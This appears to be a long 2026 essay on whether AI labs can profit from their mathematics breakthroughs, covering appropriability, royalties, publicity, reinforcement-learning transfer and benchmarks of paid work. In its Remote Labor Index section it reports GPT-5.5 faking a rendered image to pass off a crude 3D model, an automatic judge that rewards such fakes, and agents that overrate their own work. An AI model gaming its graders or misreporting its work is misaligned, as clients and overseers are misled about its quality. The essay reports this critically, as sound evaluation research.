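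The real numbers are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, and find that acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since the first coding agents. They published this in September, before the loss data appeared, and thought the effect was growing. Their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

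It is less clear that the lab would keep the gains. Better algorithms have already cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.5-fold a year. A saving this large would make a company rich if no other company had it, but rival labs have improved too. Researchers who change employers also take ideas with them, which Arrow listed as one way information escapes. If the labs' models stay close in quality, faster research will mostly give customers better models at lower prices.

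Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. Models could become much better at improving AI algorithms without improving as much at the work customers pay for, in which case a lab's research would be fast but its sales would be slow. This depends on whether skill at improving algorithms carries over to other work, which is the question raised by premise 3.

### Products that use the same ability

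Selling a product avoids both of Arrow's problems. Customers can try it before they pay, and much of what it produces is useful only to them. For example, a proof that one bank's software never sends the same payment twice is worthless to a bank with different software, so it hardly matters that that bank could copy it.

Such a proof can be valuable in software. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how Amazon engineers rebuilt the program that decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud service, a decision it makes a billion times a second. A mistake could expose customers' data or lock them out. The engineers wrote the new version in a language that lets a computer prove it behaves exactly like the old one. That gave them the confidence to optimize it heavily, and it runs three times as fast. The project took four years. If AI models can do most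 of the proving, many more companies could afford such a project, and some would pay the labs for it.

AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. A verification program confirmed that the new circuit still gave the right answers, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. UPS has estimated that its route-optimization software saves $300 million to $400 million a year. The company developed the software for its own drivers, so it kept the savings. If a lab had supplied the mathematics, UPS would still have owned the trucks and the delivery data, and the lab might have earned no more than a software fee.

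Cryptography is the field where a new mathematical result can affect everyone at once, and also the clearest example of a lab getting little in return. The Anthropic paper whose title leaked is about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to stay secure against quantum computers. Some of the new standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These standards use lattices with extra structure because they allow shorter keys. Just before the release, Aaronson wrote that because of the AI's algorithm, these structured problems could no longer be considered hard for a quantum computer. But Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, judges that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards.

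Both agree that there is no immediate danger. The attack requires a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built, and Aaronson adds that it would be impractically slow even on such a machine. He expects cryptographers to fall back on less structured lattices with longer keys.

Anthropic published the papers. The attack might have been worth more if kept secret, at least to a spy agency or a criminal, but no lab could openly sell it to such buyers and remain a trusted supplier to banks. There may be more results like this. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has advised an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, and that large companies and AI labs have issued a joint warning. It cites press reports that the warnings followed separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that some people now call the coverage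 overblown.

In 2024 the White House estimated that US government agencies alone would spend about $7.1 billion by 2035 to replace the old encryption. Most of that money will go to the companies that maintain the affected computers and software. The lab that discovered the weakness can earn part of it by selling a model that finds and rewrites the outdated code, but so can any rival with a good coding model.

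### A share of what customers make

A lab and a partner can also agree, before anyone knows what the research will produce, that the partner will pay the lab a percentage of whatever a discovery earns. The partner then does not have to value a discovery it has not seen. Peterson notes that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, proposed this on January 18, 2026, when she brought up licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome-based pricing for scientific uses of AI.

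OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks is the best test so far. GPT-5 proposed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The partners reported cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40 percent, and Ginkgo now sells a reaction mix based on the work. The companies have not published terms showing whether OpenAI receives a royalty, an ownership share or only payment for the use of its model.

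Ginkgo has the laboratory, the product and the customers, which Teece would have predicted it needed. It could replace OpenAI's model with a competitor's if the royalty were too high. An AI lab's bargaining position is better when its model is clearly ahead of the others, but the two solutions to Valiant's conjecture (VP versus VNP) suggest that such leads can be short.

Some partners prefer to build their own models. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, stopped working with OpenAI in 2025, saying that it needed models built for its robots while OpenAI had broader aims. Peterson sees this as a limit on how much AI developers can earn from such partnerships, because customers who must keep adapting the AI to their own product have a reason to do the work themselves.

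A lab can avoid depending on partners by owning more of the business, but then it takes on the costs. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off from Google DeepMind, develops its own drug candidates and could earn the full profit on a successful drug. It also has to pay for trials, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Anthropic bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, in 2026 for a reported $400 million. OpenAI has a stake in Thrive Holdings and majority ownership of a services business, the OpenAI Deployment Company. Outside investors in the Deployment Company will reportedly receive a return of at least 17.5 percent, so OpenAI does not keep everything that business earns.

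Royalties would take years to become significant. A 3 percent royalty on a drug with $1 billion in annual sales brings in $30 million a year. If only one candidate in ten succeeds, each is worth an average of $3 million a year, starting perhaps a decade from now. Pricing by outcome works best where someone can measure the result quickly and see who caused it, as with a lower electricity bill. None of the arrangements Peterson describes pays a lab for a theorem, and one that did would be hard to design because a theorem's eventual user may be a company that does not yet exist.

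### Results as publicity

Mathematicians have long been rewarded with reputation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a profession in which the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine-learning company, thinks his best work was a set of definitions that made later proofs easy, but he gained his standing by using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. OpenAI uses the same system of rewards when it publishes a solution to a famous problem, with customers and investors in place of hiring committees.

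Several critics consider publicity the whole purpose. The front page of Peter Woit's blog, *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026), includes a post headed "The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt" about OpenAI's October 26 announcement of a result on the equations behind the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit teaches in Columbia University's mathematics department. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a satire by a theoretical physicist that the mathematician Terence Tao published on his blog, calls the 722 October manuscripts a "marketing gimmick to raise hype for an IPO" (initial public offering).

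The best-known protest, made on different grounds, is a declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, issued on September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories wrote that AI companies are using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and that the goals of the companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They argued that mathematicians solve problems as a means to understanding, which takes years of talks, simplification and teaching. They also objected that the labs rush to announce solutions without properly crediting earlier work.

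The economist Joshua Gans was unsympathetic to the mathematicians. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) points out that they chose the Millennium problems, attached $1 million to each and never excluded computers. He is not surprised that AI engineers, who are obsessed with benchmarks, went after these problems. Gans has a point about the incentives, but a prize for a solution does not settle how the winner should treat people already working on the problem.

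Whatever the motive, OpenAI got weeks of worldwide publicity cheaply. At Willison's retail prices, the tokens for its whole September effort cost $15 million, roughly the price of two 30-second advertisements during the 2026 Super Bowl, for which NBC charged about $8 million each.

Showing that the coverage brought in money is much harder. The evidence is best for recruitment, though it comes from another field. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers from different employers to the same young biologists and found that companies that let them publish offered lower pay. If mathematicians and AI researchers feel the same way, a lab known for open scientific results can hire better people for the same money. But the declaration shows that the September announcement lost OpenAI some goodwill among the people it might want to hire.

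Peterson cites reports from September 29 and October 5 that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts on October 6. The timing fits the critics' suspicions, but a company that raises money almost continuously will have a funding round near any announcement. Investors could also see OpenAI's sales, and no public evidence separates the theorems' effect on investors from that of revenue growth.

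Publicity does not always win lasting customers. IBM's Watson system beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on national television in 2011. IBM used the fame to launch a health-care business and spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for it. The publicity led hospitals to try Watson, but they did not find it useful enough to keep. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of the business's data and software, reportedly for about $1 billion.

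The effect may also weaken as such proofs become more common. A proof of a famous conjecture made headlines in May, and by late November two labs were proving the same conjecture on the same day. Bessis's phrase "theorem economy" suggests the problem, since theorems that serve as a currency would lose value as they became easier to produce.

### Who gets the money, and when

Although Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, he wrote that mathematical progress "eventually pulls the rest of science and technology" along with it. History supports him, but the delay matters a great deal to a company with bills to pay. The Fields medalists put it at decades or centuries for ideas that become tools for the whole population.

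In 1917, for example, the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from its sums along straight lines. A CT scanner does this with X-rays taken from many angles. EMI's scanner reached American hospitals 56 years after Radon's paper, long after any patent would have expired. The two men who later shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner had developed their methods without knowing of the paper. Radon earned nothing from it, and EMI, which turned the idea into a product, lost the market.

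A mathematical result can have economic effects well before anyone builds the machine needed to use it. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently and so break RSA encryption. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, points out that people still use RSA 32 years later because nobody has built a quantum computer that can break it. But Shor's algorithm helped create a field of research and attract investment to it. The money went to people building hardware and new forms of encryption.

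Long delays make even large benefits worth little today. Suppose a theorem will produce $1 billion of value 50 years from now. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is worth $8.5 million today. If the lab could keep 2.2 percent, Nordhaus's average for innovations of all kinds, its share would be worth about $190,000. This easily covers the computing cost of each full solution in the October release, which was $1,700 to $17,000. But it would take more than 50,000 such theorems to pay for a family of models that cost $10 billion to develop.

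The calculation looks much better for the public. András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the purpose of mathematics is to add to public knowledge, and that researchers should not keep AI away from open problems just to preserve their way of working. He mentions differential equations and topological data analysis, which researchers have applied to detecting and treating cancer. If he is right, the labs are giving the world something valuable.

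The delay could become much shorter if AI models also do the work of understanding and applying the results, as Aaronson allows. At present that work depends on mathematicians, whose willingness to do it is a complementary asset in Teece's sense. The medalists similarly wrote that AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive without people to develop them. If models took over this work, a lab could earn income within months by charging for the tokens they used to search thousands of new theorems for something an engineering company needs. But the theorems are public, so a competitor's model could search them just as easily, and the company would have no reason to hire the lab that proved them unless that lab also had the better or cheaper model.

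## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work

Since theorems bring in so little money, the labs' mathematics matters financially mainly as a sign of what else their models can do. Premise 3 is that it is a poor sign, because mathematics suits these models for reasons that do not apply to most paid work. Premise 4 is that a lab with a broadly capable model would have demonstrated it on more lucrative work. The best evidence on premise 3 comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on mathematics and test it on something else. Several groups have also tested models on paid work itself. Those tests are a better guide to what a lab can sell, but they do not show where the skill came from.

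### How a model learns from checkable answers

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and those like the failures less likely. The process repeats with new problems.

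A common version of the method compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The adjustment applies to every word of an attempt, including the reasoning, although the program checked only the final answer. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

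Reinforcement learning also needs a quick way to check answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a fairly small model for 200 rounds, with 512 problems per round and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. At ten minutes per attempt, a person would have needed more than 130 years of full-time work to grade them. A program can compare two numbers almost instantly. This is the main reason the method favors mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds only a few other suitable fields, such as formal logic, games and factual questions with answers in a database.

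Code is a little harder to check reliably than mathematics. Cheng and colleagues rewarded a program for the share of ten tests that it passed, but a faulty program can pass all ten. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a sound program also sometimes fails because of its formatting or an unusual case.

Being able to check answers is useful after training too. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88 percent chance of being right at least once, and a checker will find the correct answer. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the 20 answers at random has only a 10 percent chance of being right. Running 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem made sense partly because a computer could check what they found, whereas a company that asked 10,000 agents for a marketing plan would have to read and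 judge the plans itself.

Another explanation for AI's success in mathematics, from Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, is that mathematicians write down how they reason, whereas a cook or a plumber relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words. But Go suggests that being able to check results matters more. Strong players cannot fully explain their moves, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed them with the help of a vast number of games against itself, because a program could always determine who had won.

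### Grading work that has no single right answer

Labs have several ways to extend reinforcement learning to work that a simple program cannot check. The oldest is to train a second model as a grader. People compare pairs of answers, and the grader learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. In a standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

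If the grader scores answer A one point above answer B, there is a 73 percent chance that people prefer A, and a three-point lead raises that to 95 percent. Once trained, the grader can score millions of answers without further help from people. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses such a grader for search tasks, checks simple answers by exact matching and tests code by running it. For mathematics, logic and science, it also uses graders that judge whether a differently worded answer means the same as the reference answer.

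Written criteria make the grader's job more definite. A lawyer might list the points that a good memo has to cover, and a model then checks the memo for each one. The company Mercor grades models this way in APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the method reasonable there because the criteria are fairly objective facts. For example, one task is to determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. It would be harder to write criteria for whether a memo would reassure a nervous client.

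Simulated workplaces add the files and computer systems that surround a task in a real job. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find what it needs among files from unrelated clients and half-finished projects. A lab can build a similar simulation of a company's computer systems for training and reward the model for the final result, such as a correct entry in the accounts. Some office work becomes checkable this way, once someone has built the simulation.

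Mathematics is less checkable than premise 3 suggests. A solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem is usually a written argument, so a program cannot grade it by comparing final answers. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the OpenAI team that reached gold-medal level in 2025 used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and no formal proof tools. At least some of OpenAI's success in mathematics therefore came from methods that it could also try on essays or business plans. The methods may not work as well there, because mathematicians agree much more about what makes a proof correct than clients do about what makes a plan good.

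### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first evaluated more than 20 downloadable models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Most had improved at mathematics but not much elsewhere, and some had become worse at other tasks. Because the models differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct final answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

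The versions trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation both improved at mathematics but differed on other tasks. On four tests that require little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, the average score rose from 46 to 53 percent after reinforcement learning and fell to 21 percent after imitation. On tests of science, programming, planning and medical knowledge, it rose from 30 to 51 percent after reinforcement learning and to 45 percent after imitation. Imitation also changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics, which may be why the model lost other skills.

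The size of the transfer is less certain than these averages suggest. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-trained model and the tests that require reasoning, they get about 80 percent. Most of this comes from the planning test ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model on ACPBench, it scored 54.3 before training and 66.1 afterwards. The two teams probably ran the test or read the answers differently. If Cheng's starting score replaces Huan's, the 80 percent falls to about 14 percent. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model learning to give answers in a form that the grader could read.

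Cheng and colleagues trained on problems from the same collection and added a second base model, Google's Gemma 3. The table shows some of the scores they reported before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
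| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen became better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. Gemma improved only slightly in mathematics, so it had less to transfer, but that would not explain why its other scores moved in opposite directions. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with training by imitation, Qwen scored 63 percent on the mathematics competition, nearly twice as much as the reinforcement-trained version, but its programming score fell from 29 to 19 percent. A customer who chose between the two versions of Qwen by mathematics score would have picked the one that was worse at programming.

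Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model uses. Suppose that on some new task a model tries calculation 50 percent of the time, a search through all cases 30 percent of the time, and looking for clues in the text 20 percent of the time. Training on mathematics suppresses the third strategy, so calculation rises to 62.5 percent and search to 37.5 percent. The model's success rate then rises from 30 to 37.5 percent if only the search works on the new task, but falls from 50 to 37.5 percent if either the search or the clues would work. Whether the training helps or hurts therefore depends on which strategies the task needs and how often the model used them before.

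This example leaves out any improvement in how well the model carries out a strategy. Cheng and colleagues also found that training did more than make the model favor strategies it already used. The average number of different strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but about 13 percent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these could be rare strategies that the base model would have used with more attempts.

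Researchers have also trained models on other kinds of work to see whether they improve at mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics with an automatic check, and another on ordinary conversation with a grader model trained on human preferences. On a standard mathematics test, the base model scored 71.6 percent, the mathematics-trained copy 79.8 and the conversation-trained copy 79.2. On a programming test, the scores were 58.5, 82.9 and 82.3. An analysis of the mathematics mistakes showed that both copies made fewer reasoning errors, so better formatting does not explain the gain.

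The copies differed much more in conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the base model scored 4.3 percent, the mathematics-trained copy 29.9 percent and the conversation-trained copy 61.2 percent. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions as the mathematics-trained copy, drawn from many subjects, scored only 30.3 percent.

These experiments are evidence against any version of premise 3 that says mathematical training is useless elsewhere. But they give little support to the idea that mathematics is a special route to general ability, since training on conversation improved both mathematics and programming about as much. Mathematics did transfer better than code in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, where models learned to pick the best of several solutions. Practice on mathematics also made them better at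 choosing between programs, while practice on programs helped only a little with mathematics. But all these models are tiny by the standards of the leading labs, which also train on many kinds of task at once, so the experiments cannot show how much of a frontier model's skill at contracts comes from its practice on proofs.

### Why scores that rise together do not prove transfer

Epoch AI ranked frontier models by their scores on each test in its collection and calculated how closely the rankings agree, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at other things.

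Models that score higher in one subject would also score higher in another even if skill didn't carry over between them. Suppose a lab doubles its budget each year and spends half on mathematics exercises and half on accounting exercises, and neither helps with the other. Each new model will still be better than the last at both subjects, so ranking the models by either subject will give the same order. Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates has a similar effect, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

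Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines all the scores, so a lab that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, a lab has to work on each skill separately, but does so because customers want many skills. Burnham found that a single statistical factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, which could happen in either world. A much weaker second factor separated Anthropic's then-current Claude models, which were good at working as agents, from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the labs' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that his analysis relied mostly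 on tests of reasoning and mathematics, which would make one general factor look more important than it is.

Newer models also improve unevenly within a single field. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's famous mathematics model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three coding tests. Astra scored 56 percent to Sol's 37 on one test and somewhat higher than Sol on another, but slightly lower on the third, with 68 percent to Sol's 72.

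A contingent world would be less bad for the labs than premise 3 implies. They could still sell a model that does accounting, but they would have to pay separately for the accounting skill, and spending on mathematics would do little to reduce that cost. A model's skill at mathematics would then predict the lab's revenue from accounting only to the extent that it showed the lab was good at training models in general.

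### The labs' own case for mathematics

OpenAI's researchers argue that the underlying ability is general. In an April 2026 interview, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck said that a proof requires long, consistent reasoning in which one mistake can ruin everything. To manage this, a model has to notice and repair its own errors. Bubeck expected this ability to help in other sciences too, much as OpenAI argued in its May announcement. His colleague Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor, said he solved a 42-year-old problem with ChatGPT in about twelve hours, catching its errors and steering it toward promising ideas. His account shows that the model was useful, but he did much of the checking himself.

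Bubeck also compared models with students, who study mathematics to learn to think logically, even if they will never write another proof. The evidence that this works in humans is disappointing. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied thousands of American high-school students and found that the subjects they took made little difference to their progress on a test of general reasoning. Models may learn differently from teenagers, so the training experiments are better evidence than the analogy.

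In August, after OpenAI released Astra's first ten results, the company's Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to Alberto. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of an Epoch AI collection. It also reported that Brown thought more computing power might bring the Millennium problems within reach. He was proved right within weeks, when OpenAI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes.

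His remark about conjectures is more relevant to premise 3. A computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new question is interesting, and the famous results since August have mostly answered questions that people had already asked. Paid work often starts before anyone has found the right problem to solve, as when an executive asks why sales are falling.

### What a lab's choice of showcase reveals

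The strength of premise 4 depends on how much more likely a lab is to showcase mathematics if its model is narrow than if it is general. A lab with a general model might still showcase mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof while customers' work is private. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.8, and a lab with a narrow model would do so with probability 0.9. Seeing the showcase then multiplies the odds that the model is narrow by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who initially gave a 50 percent chance that the model was narrow should raise that to about 53 percent.

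The showcase would be much stronger evidence if labs with general models rarely chose mathematics. If the probability that such a lab chooses it were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the odds would rise by a factor of 4.5, and a starting estimate of 50 percent would become 82 percent. But a probability that low is implausible, because theorems are an easy way for any lab to get publicity.

A lab's failure to publish results on paid work would be a better sign that its model is narrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab with a general model would publish good results on office work with probability 0.9, and a lab with a narrow model with probability 0.3. Publishing nothing would then multiply the odds that the model is narrow by seven, while publishing good results would multiply the odds that it is general by three. Labs have published such results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement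 from September, claims the lead in using computers, browsing the web, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work before it mentions any mathematics. These claims deserve some skepticism because OpenAI chose which tests to report, but a critic can no longer say that the company had nothing to show besides mathematics.

In the email that Marcus published, Newport also noted that OpenAI had assigned some of its best people, such as Brown, to mathematics. This is harder to dismiss as advertising, because such researchers' time is scarce and they could have worked on something that sells. But OpenAI says that the model behind the Erdős result was general-purpose, and if so, much of the researchers' effort also went into products. Newport's case would be stronger if a lab had put its best researchers and ample computing into automating a well-paid office job, with a good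 way to measure success, and failed while its mathematics kept improving.

### Tests of paid work

Few tests measure office jobs directly. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the effort in testing AI goes to subjects like mathematics and coding, although the related occupations make up only 3.5 percent of American jobs. Newport's comparison of the labs to a drunk searching under a streetlight therefore also applies to the people who test models. Since 2025, however, several groups have built tests from work that people are paid to do.

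FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, stays closest to the checkable domains. It grades changes to software by whether the maintainer, the person responsible for the program, would accept them. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every automatic test because it is confusing or will be hard to update later. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) is 49.1 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2. So even in programming, where the labs can train against automatic tests, the best of these models met the maintainers' standard about half the time. FrontierCode also leaves out much of a programmer's job. The US Department of Labor lists 17 tasks for software developers, including analyzing what users need before anyone writes code.

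GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers much more of the economy. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a report on an insurance investigation. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won or tied 13.7 percent of the comparisons. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking beats experts in 70.9% of professional tasks* gives 38.8 percent for GPT-5. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro.

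That is very fast progress on work with no single right answer, and it is the strongest evidence here against a pessimistic reading of premise 3. But OpenAI made the test and sells the models. The tasks are also unusually tidy, because each comes with all the necessary information and the model never has to ask a question or search a messy file system. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of the tasks call for a view of a period that has since passed, which may make them easier. They conclude that a perfect score would change how people do these jobs without showing that a model could replace them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in newer results from Artificial Analysis in June, with a rating of 1890. This rating only compares models with one another, so it can't be used to update the percentages that compare models with human experts.

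Models do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its 240 projects, which freelancers had completed for paying clients on the website Upwork. The projects include product animations, building plans, music, data analysis and web applications, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Three people compare each AI product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system at launch in 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained that an earlier figure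 of 16.1 percent covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testing was complete.

Fable 5 failed about five in six of these projects in the same month that an Anthropic mathematician announced that Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. Premise 3 predicts this kind of contrast. But most of the projects involve pictures, video, sound or three-dimensional models, which have long been weak points for these systems, so the result is weak evidence about law or accounting. The projects also exclude anything that requires talking to the client. Longer projects were not harder for the models, whereas in coding a task's length is a fairly good guide to its difficulty.

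The testing also casts doubt on two of the labs' hopes for transfer. Bubeck expects mathematical training to teach models to find their own mistakes, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and improved when a separate agent criticized it. The Center also built an automatic judge to open the files and decide whether a client would accept them. The Center calibrated it to match human graders' overall pass rate on earlier models, but its pass rate on newer models was far too high. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25 percent. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Training models with such a judge would reward fakes, which is a serious problem for the plan to extend reinforcement learning to this kind of work.

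Success on the index also does not mean the work is cheap. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every project used the full $150, each acceptable product would cost about $950 in computing, compared with the average of $633 that clients paid the freelancers. The $950 is an upper limit on computing costs, since most projects stayed within the budget, and it excludes the cost of checking which products are acceptable.

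EconEvals, by Wan and colleagues, gives up some realism to cover the whole economy. The Department of Labor divides American work into about 2,100 activities. The researchers drew test questions for 143 of them from 4.5 million real chatbot conversations and used a model to generate questions for the rest. Another model judges whether each answer is better or worse than that of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The published scores from July 2026 cover ten models, almost all from 2025. Among the activities with a clear winner, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came first on most. The results predict how models rank on GDPval moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67. EconEvals tests single chatbot answers, so it leaves out agents that work for hours with files and software, and its automatic judge could have weaknesses.

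Wan and colleagues also had a model play a worker and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save. By this estimate, workers in 47 percent of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks. An older method, in which a model rates each task against a list of AI abilities, gives 69 percent. For example, the older method predicts that a restaurant host taking reservations would save 80 to 100 percent of the time. The step-by-step estimate is at most 25 percent, because a chatbot not connected to the booking system cannot update the waiting list.

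The step-by-step estimates rest on a simulated worker, so they are guesses about real offices. Still, they suggest that ability is only part of what limits sales. Among the tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79 percent showed little or no use of Claude in Anthropic's data. Besides physical work, the most common obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot cannot reach, and better mathematics would not remove these.

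## What businesses pay for and what they gain

Tests of paid work measure what a model can do, but a lab earns money only if customers think the work is worth its price, as many evidently do. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in $10 billion after a jump of nearly 50 percent, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mathematicians could supply only a tiny part of this revenue, so the labs depend on other customers gaining enough to keep paying.

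### What the labs sell

Anthropic mainly sells tokens. In the first nine months of 2026, usage charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of its revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. These figures come from Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus the company amended on November 2 for its planned share sale. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2026 that consumer subscriptions made up only about 5 percent of Anthropic's run rate, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. If so, companies also pay for most of the subscriptions.

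OpenAI started with consumers. SemiAnalysis estimated that subscriptions brought in more than 65 percent of OpenAI's revenue early in 2026, and that consumers accounted for about 40 percent of its run rate. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said business customers rose above half of revenue in the third quarter. The two accounts do not quite agree, since a consumer share of 40 percent would have put businesses above half already in the spring. They may classify customers differently. By both accounts, OpenAI relies much more on individuals than Anthropic does.

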